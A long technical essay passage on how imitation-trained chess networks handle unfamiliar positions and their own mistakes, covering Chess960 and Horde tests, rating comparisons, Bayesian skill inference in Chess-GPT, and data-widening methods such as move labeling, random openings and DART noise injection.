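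Centipawns alone don't capture this distinction well. A move that loses 100 centipawns, or one pawn's worth of advantage, lowers the win percentage from 50% to 41% in an equal position, but only from 96.5% to 95.0% when the player is nine pawns ahead. Win percentage is less useful in very lopsided positions, where good and bad moves all score close to 100%. It would be a poor measure of play on the knights-and-rooks boards, for example.

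Pleiss and colleagues used centipawn loss for this reason, since many of their positions are lopsided. With two seconds of search, Leela Chess Zero's average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns depending on the kind of position. Some of this variation reflects difficulty, because positions with randomly placed pieces contain more tactics and bad moves in them can lose more. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers divided each language model's average loss on its legal moves by the loss from random legal moves on the same kind of position. The models still did worse as positions became less familiar. On randomly placed pieces, OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better than random legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment doesn't completely separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.

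Another way to control for the position is to keep the board the same and change the rules. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identical positions under standard and atomic rules. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the pieces next to it. The average loss of win percentage was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under the atomic rules, and more reasoning reduced the gap but didn't close it.

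*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, which reports the same work, used positions where habits from standard chess lead to bad atomic moves. It found that the difference was hidden when positions weren't filtered this way. Language models that can read the new rules are very different from move-imitation networks, but the same thing could happen with any network. Its average loss over a broad set of positions may look fine even if it fails badly in the few where its habits are wrong.

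### Whole games

The network solved puzzles with the missing kinds of position nearly as often as ordinary puzzles, finding the complete solution to 54.7% of them compared with 58.8%. But puzzle accuracy can rise while playing strength falls. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong Leela network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points.

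Mészáros and colleagues had their network play whole games in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings, levels 0 to 4, with 100 games between each pair of players. Standard games began from known openings. For Chess960, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before the players took over.

The third tournament used Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture all the pawns. The opponents were the corresponding levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants.

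| Game | Network's place among six | Its score | Its Elo relative to the tournament average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3rd | 61% | +88 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% | −110 |
| Horde | 6th | 15% | −350 |

In the first two tournaments, the network played the same five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished about 105 points above their average in standard chess and about 130 below it in Chess960. This is a fall of about 240 points, if the weakened versions play both games equally well. The figure probably understates the effect, because Stockfish played the opening, where Chess960 differs most from standard chess.

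In Horde, the network won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colors.) The network's training had included no positions without a white king and no games in which the goal was to capture every pawn. Its tendency to capture pieces probably helped it as Black.

### Why the Chess960 results disagree

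The same network was rated 1550 on Lichess in standard bullet (very fast games) and 1571 in Chess960, so the unfamiliar starts apparently made no difference. This is puzzling because Ruoss and colleagues' smallest ChessBench network, which has 9 million parameters, had been rated 2054 in blitz but only 1539 in Chess960.

Differences between the pools of players make both comparisons unreliable. Lichess rates Chess960 separately, so the same rating can reflect a different strength there. In Mészáros and colleagues' bullet games, 14% of opponents were human and the average opponent was rated 1572, compared with 57% and 2041 in Chess960.

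The network won 24% and drew 41% of its bullet games, and won 23% and drew 14% of its Chess960 games. With these scores and the opponents' average ratings, the Elo formula gives about 1530 for bullet and 1890 for Chess960. It is hard to believe that the network is that much better at Chess960, given its results against Stockfish. The average probably combines weak opponents it beat with very strong ones it lost to. Two nearly equal ratings from such different opponents are poor evidence that the network plays both games equally well. The smaller network's 515-point fall is also a difference between ratings from two pools, so its exact size means little.

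Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely on memorized openings too. Shuffling the pieces would then weaken both the network and its human opponents, so its rating against them could stay the same. Stockfish searches in both standard chess and Chess960, so games against it would show how much strength the network loses. The smaller network's results fit this explanation, because its opponents were nearly all programs. The explanation is plausible, but the published results don't separate games against people from games against programs. If it is right, the network's Chess960 rating should be clearly higher against people than against programs.

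Draws may also have held down the bullet rating. The network receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, at which point either player can claim a draw. Mészáros and colleagues blame this for the network's many draws on Lichess. If it was winning many of those games, its 1550 rating understates its strength, and its true level in standard chess may be well above its level in Chess960.

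The two networks are also quite different, although their training positions came from the same games. The smaller one learned the value of every legal move from about 41 billion training examples. The larger one learned only the best move, from about 2.6 billion examples, and was much weaker at standard chess, with a blitz rating of 1493. The smaller network may really have lost more strength, because a stronger player has more to lose when its knowledge of ordinary openings stops being useful. Testing this would require both networks to play the same engines in both games, starting from the first move.

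The tournaments against Stockfish are the best evidence for now, because the opponents stayed the same. They show that a network can choose legal moves more than 99% of the time in Chess960 and still play considerably worse than in standard chess.

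## What happens after the network's own mistake

A network that loses a bishop has to play on without it, but whether it also starts to choose worse moves depends partly on its input. A network given only the current board has no information about how the position arose, so it will err again only if the new position is unfamiliar or hard to play. If the input includes the game's earlier moves, the blunder itself can make further bad moves more likely. Players who have just blundered are weaker, on average, than players who haven't, so a network trained to predict people's moves should assign a higher probability to bad moves after a blunder. When the blunder was its own, the network may then play the bad moves it predicts.

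### Networks that see only the board

The ChessBench networks are of the first kind. Their input is a FEN string, a line of text that gives the position of the pieces, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. The strongest network learned to predict Stockfish's value for every move instead of copying its best move, so it isn't strictly a move-imitation network. Like the others, it learned only from recorded positions.

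In one of its games, this network gave up a rook for a knight because it rated the resulting position as better for its side. Stockfish's evaluation differed, and the chess masters Ruoss and colleagues recruited to study the games agreed with Stockfish's. On the next move, the network's values matched Stockfish's. The network's input did not include its earlier misjudgment, and it went on to win.

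The masters also found that a single tactical blunder in each game, which the opponent refuted, could explain most of the network's losses to other programs. In their example, the network blundered on move 21, losing a bishop for a pawn on the edge of the board, and was checkmated on move 61.

These losses seem to come from one serious error rather than compounding, but they can't rule compounding out, because later blunders hardly affect the result against strong opponents. The paper doesn't report blunder rates before and after the first blunder, which are needed to tell whether errors compound.

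Scoring every move of the network's games with Stockfish could show whether it plays worse after its first blunder. Its average loss per move after that blunder would need to be compared with a fair baseline, for example its loss in equally bad positions from the same stage of games between people. Otherwise, a higher loss might only mean that bad positions are harder to play, or that games with a blunder tend to be complicated.

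The network earned a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 games against humans and 2299 in 228 games against programs, but this gap doesn't settle the matter either. Taken at face value, it implies that a player with the higher rating would score 97% against a player with the lower one, even though both ratings belong to the same network. Either the two groups of opponents are rated on different scales, or the network's strength depends on whom it plays.

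Ruoss and colleagues' explanations for the gap cover both possibilities. The masters describe an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices, some of them unsound, which supports the idea that programs punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely. In one game, the network gave up a piece without justification, but its opponent missed the precise moves needed to gain an advantage and blundered six moves later. A program that calculates tactics well would be less likely to make those errors.

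Some evidence also suggests that the rating pools are poorly matched. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates Ruoss and colleagues' network at 2682, based on games against Stockfish at levels 0 to 10. Those opponents are also programs, so playing programs doesn't by itself produce a rating near 2299. But Stockfish is designed to make random errors at its lower levels, and the ratings for those levels come from yet another scale.

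None of Ruoss and colleagues' explanations requires the network to play worse after a mistake than before it.

### Drifting in won positions

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. ChessBench records every forced mate as a win percentage of 100%, so a mate in three has the same value as a mate in five. The highest of the 128 value bins also includes every advantage of more than about 13 pawns. In a game against a human rated 2145, the smallest ChessBench network had a forced mate in three but played a move that led to mate in five.

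That choice did no harm in itself, but the network has no record of its previous move, so it may start on a different winning plan every turn and finish none of them. Ruoss and colleagues report that their networks sometimes drew or even lost such games, because small chances of a mistake add up as a game gets longer. At a blunder rate of 1% per move, twenty unnecessary moves carry an 18% chance of at least one more blunder.

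The blunder rate stays the same and only the number of moves grows, so this isn't compounding error. Unfamiliar positions aren't the cause either. The labels don't mark which winning move makes progress, so training on more positions with the same labels wouldn't teach the network to choose that move.

Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by having Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. Drifting therefore probably explains little of the rating gap, unless it often happened in positions with fewer than five such moves. They also gave the program some memory by assigning a value of 50%, the same as a draw, to any move that would repeat the position for the third time.

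### Networks that read the moves

Apart from the rule about repetition, the best move in chess depends only on the current position. The move a person chooses can depend on more, because people follow plans and have habits. Monroe and colleagues note that Maia and Maia-2 don't use the game's history, while Allie, another network that predicts human moves, uses all of it. Their own Maia-3 receives several past boards as well as the current one.

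Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, added the last 20 moves to the input of a network that had seen only the position, and its accuracy at predicting human moves rose by 5.24 percentage points. The paper argues that a player who has just blundered thinks differently from one who is slowly building an advantage. The network also receives both players' approximate ratings, so the moves presumably give it information beyond the players' skill.

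The part that does concern skill is a matter of Bayesian inference. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 90% of the players in the training games are strong and blunder on 1% of their moves, and the other 10% are weak and blunder on 10%. Before a player has moved, the chance that the first move will be a blunder is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 1.9%

Now the player blunders. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's share by how often that group blunders:

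weak : strong = 0.1 × 0.10 : 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.010 : 0.009

After the first blunder, the estimated probability that the player is weak rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance that the next move is a blunder triples to 5.7%. After a second blunder, they rise to 92% and 9.3%. Good moves lower the estimate slowly because a strong player is only 1.1 times as likely as a weak one to avoid a blunder on any given move. It takes about 24 good moves to offset one blunder.

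This is correct as a prediction about people. If the network predicts perfectly and plays by drawing its moves from these probabilities, its games will have the same mixture as the training games. It will play like a weak player throughout 10% of its games and like a strong player throughout the rest, and average 0.76 blunders per 40-move game.

A network that ignored its own past moves would blunder at a constant rate of 1.9% per move, or 0.76 blunders per game. A network that reads its past moves averages the same number per game, but its blunders are concentrated in fewer games. At least one blunder occurs in 40% of its games, compared with 54% for the network that ignores past moves.

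In this simple model, inference about skill doesn't add errors on average unless bad moves enter the record more often than they did in the training games. That can happen when the network reaches a position it was unprepared for, or when someone else chooses the opening moves. Each extra blunder then makes later blunders more likely.

The effect should be smaller if the network always plays its most probable move, because weak players make many different mistakes, and often no single mistake is more likely than the good move.

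### Chess-GPT after random openings

In the best-known test of this idea, someone other than the network chose the opening moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, both called Chess-GPT, on the text of 16 million Lichess games. The models predict the next character of a game's move list and are never given the board, so they must infer the pieces' positions from the moves. One has 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and the other has 8 layers and 25 million.

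Karvonen looked for an estimate of player skill inside these networks using a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. On the larger network, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights, so only the difference is evidence of what the network learned.

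To raise the estimate, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations while the network played. Subtracting the difference lowered the estimate. The table gives the networks' scores against Stockfish at level 0, which is rated about 1300, with draws counted as half a win. Each network played 5,000 games from the standard start and 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves.

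| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Random openings lowered the larger network's win rate by 53 percentage points, and raising the network's estimate of the players' skill restored half of that loss. The same change restored 46% of the smaller network's loss. From the standard starting position, it raised the win rate by only 2.7 points for the larger network and 5.2 for the smaller. Karvonen suggests that the networks predict weak moves after a random opening because the players look weak. Consistent with this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

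Uneven starting positions can't explain such a large fall. Random moves often leave one side far ahead, but that shouldn't favor either player much on average, and it pulls scores toward 50%. Unfamiliar positions could explain part of the fall, because they could hurt the networks, which don't search, more than Stockfish, which does. This may account for the half of the fall that the larger network didn't recover, although the change to the skill estimate may also have been too crude to undo the whole effect.

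The probe's classification is weaker evidence than the change in scores, because the probe had only two possible outputs and was trained on games very different from those with 20 random moves. The added activations may also represent more than skill, since strong and weak players reach different kinds of positions. Still, adding them improved scores far more after random moves than from the standard starting position, as Karvonen's explanation predicts.

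The experiment is weaker evidence of what happens after a network's own mistake. Twenty random moves make a very strange record, and a single careless move that loses a pawn would probably shift the skill estimate much less.

Another of Karvonen's networks learned from games in which a strong engine always played White. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates the network's rating at 2000 as White but 1301 overall, and attributes the difference to this feature of the training games. The Black players it learned to imitate were presumably mostly weaker. How well the network played depended on whose moves it was predicting, even when no earlier blunder suggested a weak player.

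### When the moves are the network's own

A network that reads the game record treats its own blunders like a person's, as evidence about the player, even though it drew them from its own probabilities and they aren't evidence about anyone. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistaken inference a self-delusion.

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the true chance is one half.

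The mistake is easy to see in the formulas. Let θ be the hidden fact (which box has the prize), *a* the action and *o* what happens afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the expert acted, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

The middle factor is the evidence in the expert's choice. If the model acted, that factor has to go:

P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

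The notation do(*a*) marks an action as an intervention, meaning that the model took it without access to θ. The model can still learn from the action's consequences, but not from the fact that it took the action.

A second example shows how a model can get stuck. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time, and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The recorded expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries a bad machine and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so it is evidence against this machine. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, that choice is six times as likely if the machine is the best one. Despite the loss, the odds that this machine is the best one double.

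Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 tries for each of two methods. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of every run.

In chess, θ would be the skill of the player whose moves the network is predicting. The slot machines keep providing evidence about which one is best, but an opponent's replies reveal little about how well the network should play, so a mistaken skill estimate may last a long time.

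A board-only network avoids the problem because its input includes the consequences of its moves but not the moves themselves. Supplying the player's rating, as Otter does, should also help. Once θ is known, the two formulas give the same predictions, and a blunder by a player rated 2500 no longer suggests a beginner. A rating may not fully determine how well someone plays in a given game, though, since even strong players have bad days.

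More data or a larger network wouldn't remove this bias, because the network already predicts the recorded players correctly. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having the expert say what it would have done next. DAgger does something similar, but for a different reason. It helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while the bias from a hidden θ remains however good the learner is.

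### Language models and their own errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier errors in the record cause new ones. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

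An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. So, unlike in Kääriäinen's example, an old error couldn't count again at every later turn.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct. Sinha and colleagues attribute this drop to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after only correct answers, but their accuracy also fell with more errors.

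Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. In models that don't reason first, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect of those mistakes.

These results show that a flawed record can cause errors even when the task gets no harder, but not that the models were estimating anyone's skill. The models may have done badly just because they had seen few long lists of wrong sums in training.

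Language models have become much better at chess since then. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported that only one of the models it evaluated, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average Chess.com user, who is rated 611. By October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) had reported a rating of 2697, on a scale linked to Lichess, for a specialized model called Queen. That was over 450 points above Gemini and over 600 above Sol, two general-purpose models that used high reasoning effort. Each model played only 32 games, so the exact margins are uncertain.

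Game records show where in a game weaker models go wrong. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports chess matches between general-purpose models current in February 2026. On every turn, a model received the position and the complete list of moves, and it could try again if its move was illegal or badly written. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten.

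In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. The weaker models' winning chances, as estimated by Stockfish, also declined steadily after the opening. Errors that lead to further errors would produce this pattern, but so would memorized openings followed by harder positions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues favor the second explanation for the retries.

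### The same position with two records

To separate the two mechanisms, an experiment has to keep the position fixed and change only the record. Suppose a player moves the queen to a square where a pawn could take it. The opponent overlooks this and moves a knight. On the next turn, both players move those pieces back. The board and the side to move are the same as before, but the record now contains two serious mistakes.

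The network would choose a move with the flawed record and another with the original one, and Stockfish would measure how much each move lowers its winning chances. Repeating this for familiar and unfamiliar positions gives four averages:

- a difference between the two records in the same position is the effect of reading the mistakes;
- a difference between familiar and unfamiliar positions, both with sensible records, comes from the positions themselves.

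The second comparison still needs positions of similar difficulty. A board-only network is a useful check on the first comparison, because the record can affect it only through the move counters.

The flawed record is also unusual, so, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the harm could come from unfamiliarity with the record rather than an inference about skill. A third record, with moves that are just as rare but sound, could test this. If it does as much harm as the flawed one, the cause is unfamiliarity.

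*ChessArena* (2025) comes close to this experiment. It tested language models in fast games with and without the list of moves, and its measures of performance changed by only 1 to 5%. But it didn't specifically select records containing mistakes, so the average could have hidden a strong effect after blunders.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a similar check on Leela Chess Zero's network, which receives the last eight boards. Replacing the earlier boards with blanks, copies or an invented history usually changed the output little, but sometimes changed it a lot "for unclear reasons". A version retrained to play without the history was just as strong. Leela learned from games between copies of itself, so estimating skill from past moves would have helped it little in training.

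Chess-GPT would be a better network to test, since it learned from players of very different strengths and Karvonen found a way to read and change its estimate of the players' skill. If mistakes in the game record worsen the network's play through this estimate, adding them should lower the estimate, and raising it again should restore the network's play in the same position.

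## Widening the training positions and labels in advance

Before training starts, the people who build the dataset can widen its coverage of positions that follow mistakes, without running the network. They can label more moves in each position, change how often each position comes up, or disturb the games so they contain more mistakes.

### Labeling every legal move

A recorded game contains one move per position. If the player left a poisoned pawn alone, the record doesn't show what would have happened after the bishop took it. ChessBench's move values provide this information because Stockfish scored every legal move. Most legal moves are bad, so the values cluster toward zero, and a network trained on them learns about far more mistakes than the players made.

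Ruoss and colleagues compared three kinds of label, using 9-million-parameter networks and positions from a million games. They also held two tournaments, with 200 games between each pair of networks. The networks in the first tournament had all learned from the same million games, while those in the second had each learned from 40 million labels. The Elo figures are relative to the best-move network in the same tournament.

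| Label | Puzzles solved | Chose Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A million games provide 1.6 billion move values but only about 55 million position values or best moves. When trained on equal numbers of labels, the two value networks were about equally strong, so the move-value network's lead in the first tournament probably came from having 29 times as many labels. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra labels helped because they covered moves that people didn't play, or simply because there were more of them.

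The best-move network was still about 250 points behind the other two, which means an expected score of 19% against either. Coverage probably doesn't explain this gap, because the position-value network also had one label per position, and its positions came from the same games. If anything, gaps in coverage should hurt that network more, because it chooses a move by rating the position after every legal move, and people rarely reach most of those positions.

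Ruoss and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a best-move label contains less information than the values, since it records only which move ranked first. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this.

The number of bits in a label can't be the whole explanation, though. Picking one of 30 moves conveys at most 4.9 bits, and the 32 value bins these experiments normally used convey at most 5. With only 16 bins, or 4 bits, a move-value network still solved 83.0% of puzzles. The label's content probably matters more, since a best-move label doesn't separate harmless alternatives from blunders. The table supports this, because the position-value network was far stronger than the best-move network even though it chose Stockfish's move only 1.8 percentage points more often. It disagreed with Stockfish nearly as often,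 so its disagreements must have been less harmful.

Best-move labels also take about 30 times as much engine time as position values, because Stockfish has to score every legal move. More accurate labels don't seem to help much. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move changed the move-value network's puzzle accuracy from 84.0% to 83.3%, a difference well within the margin of error for 1,000 puzzles.

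Part of the 250-point gap could also come from how the networks are used. The best-move network runs once per turn, while the value networks run once for every legal move. The program also plays each move on the board before the position-value network rates the result, so it looks one half-move ahead. Testing a network that learned Stockfish's preferences among all the moves, but still ran only once per turn, would show how much of the gap comes from the label.

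Labeling every legal move covers the network's first step away from a recorded game, but not the moves after it. The value of a bad capture reflects the opponent's best reply, but the dataset contains the resulting position only if it occurred in a recorded game. Labeling all the replies too would take about 700 years of processor time instead of 24.

Widening the training data doesn't rule out a first mistake. The network that lost a bishop for a pawn on the edge of the board had trained on all of ChessBench's move values, but it still had to generalize to that position.

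### Changing how often positions come up

In principle, reweighting the data could remove covariate shift completely. Write p(*s*) for how often position *s* occurs in the training data and q(*s*) for how often it occurs in the network's own games. Then

average loss in the network's games = average over the training data of [q(*s*) / p(*s*)] × loss(*s*)

so training could multiply the loss on each position by q/p. This works only if every position the network reaches has some chance of appearing in the data, because no weight can make up for a position that is missing. Estimating q also requires running the network, and q changes as the network learns.

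Removing duplicates, as Ruoss and colleagues did, is a much cruder form of reweighting. When they restored the natural frequencies, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, and agreement with Stockfish's best move fell from 63.0% to 48.2%.

This comparison mixes two effects, because natural frequencies change which positions training emphasizes and also reduce the variety of positions. If an average game has about 70 positions, the starting position alone would account for tens of millions of the 5.1 billion training examples. With duplicates removed, it appears about 60 times, or three times for each of its 20 legal moves.

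The tests also favored the network trained without duplicates, because neither the puzzles nor the test positions, which also had no duplicates, reflect how often positions occur in real games. Ruoss and colleagues don't report games between the two networks. Every standard game passes through the opening, so the other network's extra training there might have been less of a waste in actual play.

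The size of the drop is also surprising. The 1,000 games in the test set contain about 63 distinct positions per game, and the million training games contain about 55 per game. Repeats therefore probably made up only about a fifth of all positions in the training games, and a network trained on positions at their natural frequencies would still have seen mostly positions that occur once. Losing a fifth of the variety doesn't seem enough to explain a drop of 33 percentage points, so something else about the way the program drew positions may have contributed. A better experiment would keep the number of distinct positions fixed, change only their weights, and have the resulting networks play each other.

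### Random moves before labeling

Making random moves can add new positions to the training set, which reweighting can't do. Lai (2015), in *Giraffe*, took 5 million positions from computer games and made one random legal move in each, which could produce about 175 million different positions. Giraffe is a chess engine that searches, and its search constantly reaches very unequal positions that rarely occur in real games. Lai wanted the network to evaluate these properly while still training on positions fairly close to real ones. The network trained without engine labels, learning from how its own evaluations changed as Giraffe played against itself for 12 moves from each position.

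Maesumi (2020), in *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead*, combined the same idea with engine labels by making a random move in some of the positions and having Stockfish 11 evaluate the result. Most positions in recorded games are roughly level, because a game tends to stay level until somebody makes a mistake. The random moves added more positions with a clear advantage for one side.

With a short search, the finished program chose a move as strong as Stockfish's in 83% of 500 test positions. But Maesumi didn't train a version without the random moves, so it's unclear from this result whether the random moves helped. The paper also gives the network's average error as 85 centipawns, which is much too low because it was calculated by rescaling a mean squared error of 0.017 without first taking the square root. The root-mean-square error is about 650 centipawns, though much of it may come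 from positions with a forced mate, which count as 5,000 centipawns.

Engine developers discard some of the positions that random moves produce. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) covers the small, fast value networks that Stockfish and similar engines use inside their search. It generates candidates by playing every possible move in positions from grandmaster and engine games, then keeps only the quiet ones, where a search barely changes the evaluation. According to the study, positions in the middle of a tactical exchange ruin the training. The filter makes sense for an engine that plays out captures before it evaluates a position with the network. But a network that plays without search has to handle those positions itself, and the filter would remove many of the positions that arise just after a blunder, when a piece can be won.

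### Random openings in engine training

Many engine developers put the randomness at the start of the game. In *NNUE training set generation*, Apostol asked in 2021 whether games of entirely random moves would be good enough. The engine developer Connor McMonigle recommended against it, having heard of poor results from random positions and thinking that too many of them would be hopelessly one-sided. McMonigle said the usual method was to play about four random half-moves and then let the engine play itself at a fixed search depth. Stockfish 14 learned partly from games of this kind, but mostly from positions labeled by Leela Chess Zero.

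*Generating your own datasets* describes starting from shuffled pieces and adding 4 to 12 random moves, so that some training games begin with one side already winning. These games contain both the bad position and the engine's responses to it.

For version 15.1, the Stockfish team added Chess960 positions to the training data. The new version improved most at shuffled chess, gaining up to 50 Elo points in doubly shuffled games, where the two sides start with different arrangements. It also had a new network design, so the added data may not explain the whole gain. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*, the notes on one Stockfish network, provides more direct evidence. It reports 2,215 wins and 1,042 losses in a 10,000-game test and attributes the result to adding a significant fraction of doubly shuffled games in the last round of training.

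Widening the data works well here because developers know in advance that the pieces will be shuffled, and can generate as many shuffled games as they like. The positions that follow a network's own mistakes are much harder to predict.

Stockfish's training data has since grown. The Stockfish team trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The release announcement doesn't describe the openings. Pham, in *Stockfish*, noted that the project's own program for generating games had gone several years without an update, and the replies pointed to datasets derived from Leela's games. So it is unclear how much of the current data comes from games that began with random moves.

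### Adding noise to the expert's play

The engine datasets mostly use randomness in the opening or for a single move. *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds randomness throughout a run and adjusts the amount to match the learner's errors.

1. Choose an initial noise level and have the expert carry out the task several times. Noise changes some of the expert's actions, and the run continues from wherever the changed action leads. The record stores the action the expert intended, so it shows how the expert recovers but doesn't teach the disturbance itself.
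2. Train the learner on all the runs so far by ordinary behavior cloning.
3. Compare the learner's actions with the expert's in the recorded states. Set the noise so that the noisy expert would be as likely as possible to take the learner's actions.
4. Rescale the noise to match a guess at the final learner's error. This guess can be higher than the error in the recorded states, because the learner will probably do worse when it runs alone.
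5. Collect more runs with the new noise and repeat. At the end, train the final policy on all the runs.

For a game like chess, step 3 has a simple answer. Suppose the noisy expert plays its intended move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other *M* − 1 moves at random. If the learner disagrees with the expert in *D* of *N* positions, the logarithm of the probability of the learner's moves is

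*D* × ln(ε / (*M* − 1)) + (*N* − *D*) × ln(1 − ε)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *D*/ε = (*N* − *D*)/(1 − ε), so the best value of ε is *D*/*N*, the learner's disagreement rate.

The theory behind DART limits how much the learner's error can differ between the noisy expert's runs and its own. If each error counts as 1, the difference over T steps is at most

T × √(KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the learner's runs are from the noisy expert's. Without noise, KL is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the expert never would. Noise makes every action possible, so KL becomes finite.

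The bound can still be too large to be useful. Suppose a network always plays its top move, disagrees with the expert on 1% of its moves, and faces 30 legal moves every turn. With 1% noise, each move adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence. Over 40 moves the bound is 54 errors, more than the 40 the network could possibly make. Laskey and colleagues also prove that Gaussian noise gives a lower KL divergence than behavior cloning, but their proof compares a finite number with an infinite one, so it holds even when there is far too much noise.

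The experiments are more convincing. On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger, while behavior cloning did worse than both on two of them, Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. DART also needed only a third of DAgger's computing time, largely because it retrained the learner less often.

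In another test, four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a bottle in a crowded cupboard. After 40 demonstrations, the robot succeeded 49% of the time with behavior cloning and 79% with DART. Doubling the guess at the robot's final error, which added more noise, lowered DART's success rate to 72%. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the extra noise may have been too much for the demonstrators.

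The amount of noise was critical in the simulations too. Noise with a randomly chosen pattern could match DART if its overall size was right, but much larger or smaller noise sometimes led to far higher errors. The right size is hard to know before the learner has been trained and tested, so DART estimates it along the way.

### DART's assumptions in chess

*D*/*N* is a poor choice for the noise rate in chess. At the 43% disagreement rate on ChessBench, Stockfish would play about 17 random moves in a 40-move game. Most of the network's disagreements are probably harmless, but most random moves are bad, so the disturbed games would be far worse than the network's own. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) makes a related criticism of DART, that it assumes a single best action in every state. The network's blunder rate would be a better choice. The noise should then consist of blunders too,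 because a random move is sometimes good.

DART also relies on the expert performing well despite the noise, which *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022) calls a key limitation. A walking robot can often regain its balance after a push, but one random move in chess can lose the queen, and even Stockfish may then be unable to recover against a strong opponent. All of its moves may then have nearly the same low value, so the network learns little from best-move labels in those positions. Labels should be more useful near the point where a draw becomes a loss, and reaching those positions requires smaller mistakes.

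An older program for generating Stockfish training games could make mistakes of this kind. According to *nnue-gui 1.0 released*, one setting picked a random move from the engine's top choices, and another limited how much worse that move could be than the best one.

### Random errors and a network's errors

Even when the mistakes are a better size, they still differ from the ones the network makes. A trained network usually blunders because a bad move resembles good ones. For example, the capture that lost the bishop seemed at first to win a pawn. With 30 legal moves, a random choice produces that capture only once in 30 tries on average. Most of the other tries give mistakes the network would rarely make, such as leaving the queen where a pawn can take it.

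A network's errors are also related to one another. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, for example, made some unsound sacrifices. If it overrates attacks on the king, it may sacrifice a second piece for the same reason as the first, and reach a position with an exposed king and far too few attackers. Independent random moves would match two particular moves about once in 900 tries, and three about once in 27,000. More data can make up for some of this, but the amount needed multiplies with each further move.

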